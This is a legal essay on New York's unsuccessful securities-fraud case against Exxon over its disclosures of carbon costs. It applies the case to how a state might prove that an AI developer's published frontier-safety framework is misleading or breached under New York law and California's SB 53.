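# People v. Exxon Mobil and how to prove that a company's risk disclosures misled

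## The case against Exxon and the judgment

*People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* was a civil securities-fraud suit that the New York Attorney General brought in October 2018. The dispute was over what Exxon had told investors about climate regulation, particularly how its planning accounted for carbon taxes and other rules that governments had not yet adopted. *Trial Concludes for Exxon in New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (Kerschner and Mulry, 2019) called it the first American lawsuit to reach trial over how a company manages and discloses climate risk. Judge Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury in the New York Supreme Court, the state's ordinary trial court, and found for Exxon in December 2019 (*People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Ostrager, 2019).

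The same kind of dispute could arise over artificial intelligence. In a frontier AI framework, a large AI developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, such as which dangerous abilities it tests a new model for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 requires such a document, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. Like Exxon's reports on carbon, a framework is a company's own account of how it handles a future risk, and outsiders cannot check it because the test results and internal memos that could confirm or contradict it stay inside the company. The Exxon trial, in which the state obtained the internal papers and still lost, is therefore a useful guide to what anyone would have to prove against an AI developer.

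### The shareholders' request and Exxon's two reports

In September 2013 Ceres, a group of institutional investors with nearly $3 trillion in assets, wrote to Exxon to ask about "stranded assets", meaning oil and gas reserves that climate policy might make too costly to develop. Walden Asset Management, a longtime shareholder, sent similar questions the same month. In December two more investors submitted formal proposals for the 2014 shareholder meeting. The Christopher Reynolds Foundation asked for a report on the temperature projections behind Exxon's strategic planning and on what the company was doing about climate risk. Arjuna Capital, an investment manager, asked for a report on stranded assets, and the non-profit As You Sow co-signed that proposal.

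Exxon invited the investors to a meeting in New York on December 17, 2013. About 25 people came, and a member of Exxon's planning staff showed them slides on the company's carbon assumptions. The two sponsors later agreed to withdraw their proposals, and Exxon agreed to publish reports. As You Sow's *Landmark Agreement with Shareholders* (2014) announced the stranded-assets part of the agreement on March 20. On March 31, ExxonMobil (2014) released two reports of thirty-odd pages each, *Energy and Carbon – Managing the Risks* and *Energy and Climate*.

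*Energy and Carbon: Managing the Risks* was the more important of the two reports at trial. Its first page assured readers that none of ExxonMobil's reserves "are now or will become" stranded. Fifteen pages later, it said that Exxon did not publish the economic bases on which it evaluates investments, because competitors might use them. The report therefore described Exxon's method to investors but left out most of the numbers. The state's first witness, Natasha Lamb of Arjuna, had negotiated for the report, but her testimony did not help the state. She said that Exxon had published in good faith and had "lived up to the agreement".

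### Two carbon costs

Exxon had two ways of putting a price on future climate policy, and without the difference between them the case makes no sense.

A hypothetical oil project would produce a million barrels a year and emit 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide in the process. Whether to build it depends on the oil's selling price and production cost. Climate policy can lower the price and raise the cost.

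If governments tighten fuel-efficiency standards, mandate renewable power and tax petrol, the world will burn less oil and the price will fall. Exxon represented all such policies with one number, the proxy cost of carbon, which it published in an annual forecast called the *Outlook for Energy*. The figure was about $60 a ton in developed countries by 2030 and about $80 by 2040. The forecasters fed it into a model of world demand, then set demand against supply to get an expected oil price. If the policies lowered that price from $100 a barrel to $90, the project's expected revenue would fall from $100 million a year to $90 million, even with no charge for the project's own emissions.

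The GHG (greenhouse gas) cost covers that charge. It was Exxon's assumption about what a particular project would have to pay for its own carbon emissions, under a local carbon tax for instance, and planners entered it as an expense alongside wages and steel. The hypothetical project would pay $8 million a year at $80 a ton and $4 million at $40. Exxon's internal guidance went no higher than $40 for developed countries when the reports came out, according to the post-trial brief attached to the New York Attorney General's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (2019). In the same brief, the state's lawyers wrote that the effective rate for Exxon's oil-sands projects in Alberta, Canada, was under $5 a ton, which would bring the hypothetical project's bill below $500,000 a year.

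The project's emissions strongly affect this second calculation but hardly affect the first. If they double, the GHG cost doubles, while the world oil price doesn't change. This is why the state was interested in Alberta, where extracting oil from oil sands emits more carbon than most drilling does.

The GHG cost was lower than the proxy cost because it covered only the climate policies that would impose a charge on a given project, while the proxy cost covered every climate policy that governments might adopt. Separate teams at Exxon had calculated the two figures since at least 2007. Exxon included both in the DataGuide, a confidential planning manual it sent each year to about 150 business units, and instructed planners to replace the manual's default GHG costs wherever they had better local information. Exxon published the proxy cost for 2030 and 2040 but no dollar figures for GHG costs.

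New York accused Exxon of implying to investors that it used the published figure for both purposes, when it used much lower figures or none to project its own expenses. Exxon answered that the two costs measured different things, that the proxy cost affected every project through the oil price, and that its reports had mentioned the GHG cost separately.

The parties disagreed even about terminology. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018) describes the internal figure as a "lower, undisclosed proxy cost", as if Exxon had two values for the same quantity. The state gave up part of this position before the first witness testified, when its lawyers acknowledged that Exxon used a proxy cost for demand and separate GHG calculations for projects. They said that the issue was "how that was portrayed to investors". The state's case then depended on the judge accepting its reading of certain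 sentences from 2014.

### Investigation, complaint and trial

Eric Schneiderman, then the Attorney General, subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015, and the investigation became public. It lasted three years. Exxon produced millions of pages of documents while suing unsuccessfully in federal court to stop the inquiry. In August 2018, the company's lawyers told a New York judge that the state should "put up or shut up", according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG ‘Puts Up,’ Sues Exxon Over Climate Change Disclosures* (2018).

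Schneiderman's successor, Barbara Underwood, sued on October 24, 2018. (One passage of the judgment mistakenly gives the date as June 2, 2017, but the county clerk's stamp on the complaint confirms the October date.) Underwood alleged a "longstanding fraudulent scheme" and wrote that Exxon had in effect built "a Potemkin village" to make it look as though it had accounted for climate regulation. She accused Rex Tillerson, Exxon's chief executive until he became US Secretary of State, of knowing for years that the company's statements were misleading. The complaint was broader than the case the judge eventually decided. Underwood claimed, for example, that Exxon had misled investors about how its business would fare if governments held global warming below two degrees. In the state's post-trial brief, only three questions remained: whether Exxon had misled investors about the carbon costs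 in its expense projections, whether that mattered to them, and what the remedy should be.

The judge owned Exxon shares. The Attorney General's office had waived any objection while he was supervising the dispute over the subpoena, but it asked for a different judge after it sued. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, he refused to step aside on November 7, 2018, and told the parties that he would sell his shares by the next day. The state did not appeal that ruling.

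Letitia James had become Attorney General by the time the trial opened on October 22, 2019. Over twelve days of trial, the court heard eighteen witnesses, ten of them present or former Exxon employees, including Tillerson. The state called most of the ten as hostile witnesses, so it was relying largely on testimony from Exxon's own people to prove its case. In closing arguments on November 7, the state dropped two of its four claims, which would have required proof of intent or reliance. It kept its claims under the Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud statute, and under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud in business.

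### What the judge decided

Ostrager issued his decision on December 10, 2019. The state had to prove its two claims by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they were more likely true than not, and he held that it had proved neither.

The judge ruled for Exxon mainly because he found that its statements had not misled anyone about the proxy cost and the GHG cost. The company's publications treated the two as separate, he found, and he rejected the idea that readers would have taken them to have the same value. He also saw nothing wrong in what the planners did. The DataGuide told them to prefer local information to its default figures, so a planner in Alberta who used Alberta's actual carbon rules was following its instructions.

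The judge also held that the alleged misstatements would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. He thought nobody deciding whether to buy Exxon shares between 2013 and 2016 would have acted on guesses about regulatory costs in 2030 or 2040 at projects Exxon had not identified. No investor testified that Exxon had misled them, although the state had told him it would call such witnesses. The two reports had no visible effect on the share price, and he found the state's two expert witnesses unpersuasive. He noted that the state did not allege any false statement in Exxon's annual filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which had looked into those filings and dropped the matter.

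The judge believed every Exxon employee who testified. He went further than he needed to, saying that the company's staff were uniformly committed to doing their jobs in "the most comprehensive and meticulous manner possible".

Some of these grounds mattered more than others. The state had to prove both that a statement was misleading and that it was material, meaning it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The state proved neither, and failing to prove either one would have been enough to lose. The judge's favorable opinion of the witnesses made it easier for him to accept Exxon's account of its own practice, but neither statute requires proof of bad intent, and honest employees can still produce a misleading report.

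Ostrager wrote that nothing in the opinion was meant to absolve Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change, but that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". He considered whether $80 a ton was a sensible forecast, or $5 a reckless one, only so far as it bore on what investors had understood. Exxon took the result as complete vindication. In a statement carried by MPR News' *Exxon wins New York climate change case* (2019), the company said the Attorney General had lost "even with the extremely low threshold of the Martin Act in its favor".

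### The claim of political motive

Exxon maintained throughout that the case was politically motivated. The day after Underwood sued, ExxonMobil (2018) blamed the suit on "closed-door lobbying by special interests" and pointed to a 2016 press conference that Schneiderman had held with Al Gore, the former vice president and climate campaigner. Its trial lawyer, Theodore Wells, told the judge that environmentalists and billionaires had persuaded the state to investigate. "It's almost like the Russians trying to interfere with the election," he said, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

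Exxon's defences included official misconduct, conflict of interest and selective enforcement (the complaint that the state had singled it out). The judge struck out the first two on June 12, 2019, and selective enforcement on July 17, three months before the trial. He said that Exxon had not shown any "improper conduct by officials with the state" and that the defences were "irrelevant to the merits", according to the hearing transcript quoted in the New York Attorney General's letter to a federal appeals court, *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (2020).

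Yet the same judge referred in his decision to "certain politically motivated statements" by Schneiderman and called the complaint "hyperbolic". Exxon's lawyers used this criticism in the federal suit they were still pursuing over the investigation. Anderson (2020), in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*, told the appeals court that the judge had recognised that the lawsuit "originated in" those statements and had found the complaint to be the result of an "ill-conceived initiative".

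The judge mentioned Schneiderman's statements among the events before the lawsuit that witnesses had gone over at trial, but he did not find that they had caused it. He used the phrase "ill-conceived initiative" in a passage about share prices, where he followed the reasoning of one of the state's own experts to a conclusion unwelcome to the state. He plainly disliked how the case had begun, but Exxon won because the state's evidence fell short. Exxon would have had to answer better evidence whatever Schneiderman's motives were.

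### No appeal

The state had until January 10, 2020, to appeal. Late that day, James announced that she would not and gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon’s Climate Trial Ends With Whimper as NY Won’t Appeal* (2020). She still called the trial a landmark because it was the first time Exxon had to answer publicly for its internal decisions.

Two weeks later the New York Attorney General's office said a little more, but only because Exxon's federal suit required it to write to the appeals court. The office wrote that the trial judge had made errors of law, chiefly about what counts as material, but that it had "exercised its prosecutorial discretion" and let the ruling stand. It also cited its decision not to appeal as evidence against Exxon's claim of persecution. It did not explain why it hadn't appealed if it believed it had lost through legal error. Because it didn't appeal,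 no higher court reviewed the judge's reading of Exxon's reports or his view of what a reasonable investor cares about.

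## Choosing the law to sue under

Underwood's choice of claims determined what the state would have to prove against Exxon. The state later dropped two of them, common-law fraud and equitable fraud, which come from judge-made law and are much harder to win than the two statutory claims.

A plaintiff alleging common-law fraud in New York must show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false (scienter) and intended the plaintiff to act on it. The plaintiff must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Courts require clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the preponderance standard that governed the statutory claims. Equitable fraud traditionally does not require knowledge of falsity, but it still requires reliance.

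### Why the state dropped its fraud claims

Underwood probably included the harder claims because of a time limit. In June 2018 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held in a case against the bank Credit Suisse that the Attorney General had three years to bring Martin Act claims, compared with six for common-law fraud. Underwood sued that October, four and a half years after Exxon published its two reports. Unless Exxon had agreed to pause the time limit, a three-year limit could have barred Martin Act claims based on those reports, the most important documents in the case.

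State legislators removed the problem in 2019 by giving the Attorney General as long to sue under both statutes as for common-law fraud. The Attorney General told the federal appeals court that, after this change, the two fraud claims could win the state nothing that the statutory claims couldn't. The common-law claim carried a right to a jury, but the state had already agreed to let the judge decide it. The state gave up both fraud claims "with prejudice", which means it could never bring them again.

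Exxon objected because it wanted a ruling that it had not committed fraud. Its lawyers told the federal appeals court that the state had conceded there was no fraud. The Attorney General's office replied that it was still pressing two statutory fraud claims. It added that Exxon had not asked for judgment at the close of evidence, which the office considered an admission that there was a case to answer.

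Ostrager let the state withdraw the claims but also let Exxon move for judgment on them. His decision gave the company most of what it wanted. He reasoned that because the state had failed on claims that required neither scienter nor reliance, it would also have failed on claims that required them. That follows from his findings, since common-law fraud requires a material misstatement and he had found none.

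The fraud claims affected the case even after they were gone. To plead them, Underwood had to accuse Exxon of knowing deception, and she did so forcefully, alleging a scheme "sanctioned at the highest levels of the company". The surviving claims did not require these accusations, but the accusations stayed in the complaint and looked overblown once the judge had decided that Exxon's witnesses were honest. A state relying only on the statutes could have pleaded simply that Exxon told investors one thing while its planners did another, and that a reasonable investor would have cared. It might still have lost, but it would not have invited the judge to decide whether the company's staff were dishonest.

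### What each law requires

There are more laws to choose from when suing an AI developer. The table compares the main New York options and California's SB 53. The last two rows cover both AI statutes, which use nearly the same wording on these points.

| Law | Whose view counts | What the defendant must have done | Material? | Intent? | Reliance? | Good-faith exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
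| Common-law fraud | The person deceived | Made a false statement of fact, or hid one it had a duty to reveal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary, since good faith disproves intent |
| Martin Act | A reasonable investor | Made a misleading statement or omission in connection with securities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Section 63(12), fraud | The audience the business addressed | Repeatedly or persistently acted in a way that tends to deceive | Yes, on current appellate authority | No | No | No |
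| General Business Law 349 | A reasonable consumer | Committed a deceptive act in business; since 2026, also an unfair or abusive one | Yes, for deception | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act 1421(4) and SB 53: false statements | Undefined; presumably the public and government | Made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with a framework | Yes | Not an element | No | Yes |
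| RAISE Act 1421(1) and SB 53: breach of framework | Nobody's | Failed to comply with its own published framework | Not mentioned | No | No | No |

The Martin Act, passed in 1921, is one of the broadest securities-fraud laws in the country. Since a 1926 Court of Appeals ruling, judges have read it to cover conduct that tends to mislead the investing public, even if nobody intended harm. The state need not show that anyone lost money or bought a share. In *Rachmani* (1988), the Court of Appeals adopted the federal test of materiality for the Act, under which a court weighs a misstatement against all the other information available to investors.

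Section 349 of the General Business Law is New York's consumer-protection statute. A practice is deceptive under it if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which took effect in February 2026, extended the section to "unfair" and "abusive" practices when the Attorney General sues, and the office no longer has to show that the practice was aimed at consumers. An unfair practice, roughly, is one that causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It need not involve a false statement, which could help the state when a developer's statements are too vague to prove false. For an ordinary misstatement, though, section 349 suits advertising better than a safety framework. A parent who buys a chatbot subscription because the company called it safe for children is a typical consumer,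 whereas very few people read a framework's account of biological-weapons testing before choosing a chatbot.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Martin Act or section 63(12). Private plaintiffs can use common-law fraud, the part of section 349 that deals with deception, and federal securities law.

### Whether section 63(12) is easier to prove than the Martin Act

The usual test for fraud under section 63(12) looks easy for the state to meet. A court considers whether the conduct "has the capacity or tendency to deceive", or creates an atmosphere conducive to fraud. That wording does not expressly require materiality. If the state could win without proving it, section 63(12) would be the obvious statute to use against a company whose misstatements were real but of uncertain importance.

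Nobody tested that idea against Exxon. Ostrager quoted the generous test, but he also quoted the Court of Appeals' remark that the definitions of fraud in the two statutes are "virtually identical", and he rejected the second claim along with the first. The New York Attorney General had described the law the same way. On the account in the state's post-trial brief, acts that violate the Martin Act also violate section 63(12) when they are repeated or persistent, so the second statute gave the state another way to reach the same result.

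The office made a bolder argument in its case against Donald Trump. In 2022 Letitia James sued him, his company and several of its executives under section 63(12), over annual statements of his wealth that they had given to banks and insurers. The trial judge found that the statements overstated his net worth by between $812 million and $2.2 billion a year. For several years, for example, they gave the size of his Manhattan apartment as 30,000 square feet, when it was just under 11,000. On appeal the state argued that it did not have to prove materiality for a fraud claim under section 63(12), and that the court should judge the statements by their effect on an ordinary person, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". The quoted phrase came from consumer law, through a case about how General Electric sold dishwashers.

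The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, ruled in *People v Trump* in August 2025. The five judges split three ways, with no majority opinion. Moulton (2025), writing for himself and one colleague, upheld the finding of liability but threw out the money award. Two other judges wanted a new trial on some of the transactions, and the fifth would have dismissed the case. The two who favoured a retrial joined the order only so the parties could appeal to the Court of Appeals.

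However, all five judges ruled against the state on the two points that matter here. The court held that the Attorney General had to prove materiality, because legislators had modelled section 63(12) on the Martin Act and the same federal test applied. It also held that judges must assess the capacity to deceive from the position of the people the defendant dealt with, in this case sophisticated lenders and insurers. James still won at that level because Moulton found the false valuations plainly important to a bank deciding on a loan.

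Section 63(12) requires materiality, at least for now, but the relevant reader depends on the business. For dishwashers it is a shopper who doesn't stop to analyse, and for a large loan it is a bank. In Exxon's case it would have been an investor under either statute, so the looser-sounding test would probably not have saved the state's case. The relevant reader of a safety framework is harder to identify, because its readers include corporate customers, officials, researchers and journalists. A developer would presumably argue that most of them are specialists who know how rough the science of testing is.

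Moulton thought, however, that the banks' sophistication did not oblige them to investigate, because section 63(12) concerns the conduct of the accused business, not the diligence of its counterparties. The two judges who wanted a retrial disagreed. If his view holds, an AI company could not defend a false account of its testing by saying that a careful customer would have checked, which most customers could not have done anyway.

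The other half of the test, an "atmosphere conducive to fraud", is less useful than it seems. Moulton found such an atmosphere partly because Trump's accountants compiled the figures they received and had no duty to verify them. Someone suing an AI developer could similarly argue that no outsider has audited its safety claims. But the Trump figures were also false, and an unaudited safety claim doesn't deceive anyone if it is true.

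All of this is provisional because the case was still pending on appeal in early November 2026. Both sides appealed, as the party labels in a February ruling on a side motion confirm (New York Court of Appeals, *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Trump's lawyers argue that the state has previously used section 63(12) only against widespread deception and harm to consumers, and that none of the lenders or insurers ever complained (Simpson, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026). Seventeen other states have filed a brief supporting James. Oregon's Attorney General, who led them, says fraud is illegal however sophisticated the victim (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Leads 17-State Coalition*, 2026).

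If Trump won on the ground that his deals were private ones between sophisticated parties, the ruling would hurt a case over a safety framework less than it would hurt James's, because a framework is a public document. But if the court required actual harm to consumers, the state would have difficulty winning, because the point of suing over a misleading risk statement is to act before a catastrophe. An AI company with happy customers could also argue, as Trump has, that nobody complained.

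### When a safety framework is a statement about securities

The Martin Act applies only to deception in connection with dealings in securities. Its long list of such dealings includes the "promotion" and "advertisement" of securities as well as their sale. The state had little difficulty meeting this requirement because Exxon's two reports resulted from an agreement with shareholders. Ostrager also counted Exxon's public energy forecasts and corporate citizenship reports among the information available to investors, although Exxon wrote them for a wider readership.

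A framework on the website of a listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would probably qualify too. Federal courts have read the similar phrase in federal securities law broadly since *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), where an appeals court applied it to public statements made in a way that one would reasonably expect to influence investors. New York judges don't have to follow that reading, but they have borrowed the federal test of materiality. The connection would be stronger if the company directed investors to the framework in its annual report or discussed it on an earnings call.

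The company's best reply is that it wrote the framework for regulators and engineers, and published it because state law now requires it to. I doubt that would help much by itself, since companies are also required to file annual reports, and securities law still applies to those.

A developer whose shares are not listed still sells shares to investment funds and often to its own staff. A framework published only on a web page would be hard to connect to those sales. The connection is much easier to show if the company gives the framework to investors during a funding round or repeats the framework's promises in the offering papers. Section 63(12) avoids this problem because it covers fraud in carrying on any business in New York, so it is the more natural of the two older statutes for an unlisted developer.

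### The RAISE Act

Unlike the two older statutes, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) was written with catastrophic risk in mind, and it changes what the state has to prove. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The model must have some connection to New York, but operating there in part is enough.

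Section 1421(1) requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. In it, the company must describe in detail how it handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model internally before release. Each time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

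Section 1421(4) bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

The New York State Legislature did not define "materially", so a court will have to decide whose judgment determines what is material. The best clue is in the bill's opening findings, which give its purpose as getting timely and accurate information to the government and the public. The findings do not mention investors, and section 1423 excludes a fall in share value from the property damage that can make a risk catastrophic. A developer would therefore struggle to argue, as Exxon did, that a statement was harmless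 because shareholders ignored it.

Breaking the framework is a separate violation from making a false statement, and it may be the more useful one to sue under. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and the developer then releases one untested. If it announces that the tests took place, it has made a false statement. If it keeps quiet, the state may have trouble identifying a false statement, but the developer has still failed to comply with its framework. To show that failure, the Attorney General would need the promise and proof that the tests didn't happen. The duty to comply doesn't include the word "materially", and the good-faith exemption covers only statements, so an honest oversight could be a violation, though the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation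 was.

New York had no such law to use against Exxon. It had to prove that a gap between the company's published statements and its internal practice deceived investors, whereas under the RAISE Act the gap is itself unlawful. But a similar law would not have fixed the main weakness in the state's case. Ostrager did not think Exxon had promised to use its published carbon price for project expenses, and a state alleging that a developer breached its framework would also have to prove what the developer had promised.

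Companies can also respond by promising less. The requirement of detail discourages this, since publishing a framework that isn't detailed enough is also a violation. But a developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company changes its rules on the 1st of the month, acts on them on the 10th and publishes them on the 25th, it will argue that it complied with the framework in force on the 10th, and the state will argue that the public could read only the old one. The statutory text does not settle who is right.

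Section 1427, which sets out the penalties, has a stranger gap. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with little revenue that used borrowed money to train a model above the computing threshold could break the ban without risking a RAISE Act penalty.

Section 63(12) may fill that gap, because it covers repeated illegality in business as well as fraud. Moulton explained that the state proved illegality in the Trump case by showing that the defendants had violated parts of the Penal Law. The state could try the same with repeated violations of the RAISE Act and ask for a court order to stop them, a remedy that section 1427 does not provide. Against a large developer that kept breaching its framework, the state might also avoid having to prove materiality, which Moulton required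 for fraud. No court has ruled on this approach. A small developer would argue that legislators deliberately left small developers out of the penalty clause. The state would reply that, under section 1424, the Act adds to duties under other laws and leaves existing remedies in place.

Section 1424 also matters to private plaintiffs. Section 1427 creates no private right to sue, so a customer or shareholder can't bring a claim for a RAISE Act violation. But someone who relied on a false safety statement and lost money can still sue for common-law fraud, and the Act doesn't prevent them from using the published framework as evidence.

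### California's SB 53 and the status of both laws

New York's statute is largely a copy of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's legislators passed a different version in 2025, then repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with wording that closely follows California's. Both laws have the same ban on false statements, good-faith exemption, separate duty to comply with one's own framework, and gap in the penalty clause. Under the California law, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the maximum for repeat violations is lower than New York's.

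A few differences between the California and New York laws would matter in a lawsuit. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the listed matters, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording gives a court more reason to reject vague drafting. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

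California's law protects whistleblowers better than the RAISE Act, which has no equivalent provisions. It bars developers from retaliating when employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents tell the authorities that their employer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who explained where to look could considerably shorten an investigation like the one into Exxon.

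SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 nobody can have violated it yet. A developer that leaves an old, misleading framework on its website after the RAISE Act takes effect will probably struggle to argue that it made the statement too early for the Act to cover, because the Act requires it to publish a framework and comply with it.

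The main threat to both laws is federal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress had passed no law displacing either statute by early December 2026. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. How much of the two laws survived would depend on the wording of the federal law. One aimed at state rules for AI models could remove the duties to publish a framework and obey it, yet leave general fraud law untouched. New York would then have to rely on the Martin Act and section 63(12), and would again have to prove that the company's statements misled someone about something that mattered.

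## Showing what the published statement meant

Under any of these laws, someone has to establish what the company told its readers. The two sides in the Exxon case agreed on most of the facts about the company's internal figures. They disagreed about whether Exxon had told investors, in a handful of published sentences, that it also applied the proxy cost, up to $80 a ton, to the expenses of its own projects.

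The state relied on several statements, although ExxonMobil (2019) insisted in *Exxon Mobil Corporation's Pre-Trial Memorandum* that the whole case rested on "a single sentence in a single paragraph". Near its start, the New York Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Pretrial Memorandum* (2019) lists six statements from the two 2014 reports. The sentence Exxon meant isn't among them, though the state's lawyers quoted it later. They also relied on a remark Rex Tillerson made to shareholders in 2016.

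### The paragraph with both costs in it

The sentence Exxon meant comes near the end of a long paragraph in *Managing the Risks*. The paragraph begins with the proxy cost, which Exxon described as part of its energy forecast and said might approach $80 a ton in some areas. Exxon distinguished it from a "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the harm emissions do, and described it as an effort to quantify what government policies "could cost to our investment opportunities". In the next sentence, which begins "Perhaps most importantly", Exxon said that every business segment must include, "where appropriate, GHG costs in their economics" when it asks for capital. Exxon did not define GHG costs there.

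The state read "perhaps most importantly" as introducing the most important use of the cost that Exxon had just been discussing. Exxon had distinguished the proxy cost from the social cost of carbon, and could as easily have distinguished it from the GHG cost. The state's lawyers also noted that the proxy cost supposedly covered policies on the "exploration, development, production, transportation or use" of fuels. Use concerns customers, but the other four are things an oil company does, so a reader could reasonably think the proxy cost applied to Exxon's own operations.

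Exxon replied that one of the report's authors had used "perhaps most importantly" to introduce a new subject. Tillerson gave the court the same explanation, saying "so now, we're going to give you a new thought". But the New York Attorney General pointed out that when Tillerson recited the sentence, he added the word "also", which is not in the report. That word would have made Exxon's reading much easier to defend.

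Five days before publication, William Colton, the head of strategic planning, emailed colleagues that they needed to be more precise about carbon costs in project evaluations. His edits appear to strike the word "proxy" from two sentences about projects. The judge took the email as a sign of care, and it suggests that Colton knew the costs were different and wanted the text to be right. It also suggests that whoever wrote the draft had called the project cost a proxy cost. Investors saw only the final version, where the distinction depended on the absence of "proxy", and they didn't know the word had been there.

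### "Where appropriate" and "all significant proposed projects"

For Exxon, "where appropriate" was a plain warning. The phrase implies that a GHG cost is sometimes inappropriate, and because Exxon had not published its criteria, no investor could take the sentence as a guarantee.

The state answered that "where appropriate" allowed only for trivial exceptions. Tillerson supported this reading when he testified that the phrase was meant to exclude cases where emissions were "de minimis", and that the costs belonged in a project's economics if they were "significant and meaningful". The state also relied on the summary at the end of the report, where Exxon wrote that it required "all significant proposed projects" to include a cost of carbon. David Rosenthal, Exxon's head of investor relations, agreed in court that this sentence was about GHG costs. Yet for its vast Alberta oil-sands projects,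 Exxon had included only the GHG costs that existing law imposed. In the state's view, Exxon had announced a rule with an exception for small things and then applied the exception so broadly that it defeated the rule. The state's lawyers cited a 2011 federal appeals decision about mortgage securities, in which the court held that telling investors about exceptions to lending standards does not reveal that the lender has abandoned the standards.

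"Where appropriate" concerns whether a project gets a carbon cost at all. It might excuse applying no cost to a project, but it doesn't help much in determining how high a cost should be. Exxon addressed the amount in the rest of the summary's sentence, writing that the cost reflected its "best assessment" of what "potential GHG regulations" would cost over the period to 2040. A planner who assumes that today's rules will stay the same for decades has arguably assessed existing regulations, not potential ones. Exxon could answer that this was its honest forecast for Alberta, since Tillerson testified that the province did not want to put the oil sands out of business.

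Ostrager quoted the summary sentence but did not analyse it. It was probably the most useful sentence for the state's case, because it could be false even if every reader understood that there were two costs. The state did argue that Exxon's assumption of frozen rules contradicted what it had told investors. But the state tied this argument to a larger claim that Exxon had promised to use the $80 figure for expenses, which Ostrager rejected.

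### The second report and Tillerson's remark

ExxonMobil's *Energy and Climate* gave a figure of about $80 and then stated, "This GHG proxy cost is integral to ExxonMobil's planning". The state argued that if Exxon itself combined the two names, no outsider could be expected to treat them as names for different things. Exxon had used the same combined term on a slide it showed investors in December 2013, and it repeated the sentence on its website in 2016.

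The context partly favours Exxon. The passage is about the energy forecast, and the same sentence also mentions efficiency and the declining use of coal, but not a project's expenses. Fourteen pages later, though, Exxon said that all its business units used a "consistent corporate planning basis, including the proxy cost of carbon", when they evaluated capital spending. Its witnesses said that this referred only to the oil and gas prices that every unit used, which already reflected the proxy cost. On that reading the sentence is true, if indirect. But Exxon did not limit the phrase to prices in the report, and an investor who read "consistent" would be unlikely to suspect a second, lower set of carbon costs.

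Tillerson's remark is harder to explain. At the annual meeting in May 2016, he told shareholders that Exxon included a price of carbon in its forecast and in "all of our economic models". He said climate policies affect either revenues or costs, "So we choose to put it in as a cost." At trial, Exxon took nearly the opposite position, that the proxy cost affected projected revenue.

The state called this perhaps its strongest evidence of what investors had heard. Ostrager said in a footnote that Tillerson had been discussing the annual forecast and that his words "easily square" with his testimony, but did not explain how. A better defence is that by 2016 Exxon had raised its default GHG costs for developed countries to match the proxy cost from 2030 onwards, so a project that used the defaults did count the published price as an expense. That defence does not cover Alberta, however, and Tillerson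 had also said that "everything gets tested against it".

### Why the judge accepted Exxon's reading

The judge looked at everything Exxon had published and found the same distinction between the proxy cost and emissions costs in several places. In its corporate citizenship reports for 2014 and 2015, Exxon described the proxy cost and added that business lines had to include an estimate of emissions costs "where appropriate". It used similar words in its 2016 answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures. The judge wrote that the emissions costs in the citizenship reports were "clearly a separate and distinct metric". He also cited Exxon's warning that it did not publish the economic bases of its investment decisions, the separate sections for the two costs in the confidential DataGuide, and the state's concession at the opening of the trial that both costs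 existed.

The warning about economic bases is a good reason, because readers who know that a company is withholding its project assumptions have less cause to think the one number they can see applies to everything. The citizenship reports and the CDP answers add less than they seem to. They place the two ideas side by side in much the same words as *Managing the Risks*, so anyone who misread one would probably misread the others. Exxon's 2013 submission to CDP is better evidence, because it mentions a cost on emissions in Exxon's "project evaluation systems" in a different section from the proxy cost. The DataGuide and the concession prove only that Exxon had two costs, and no investor had seen the DataGuide.

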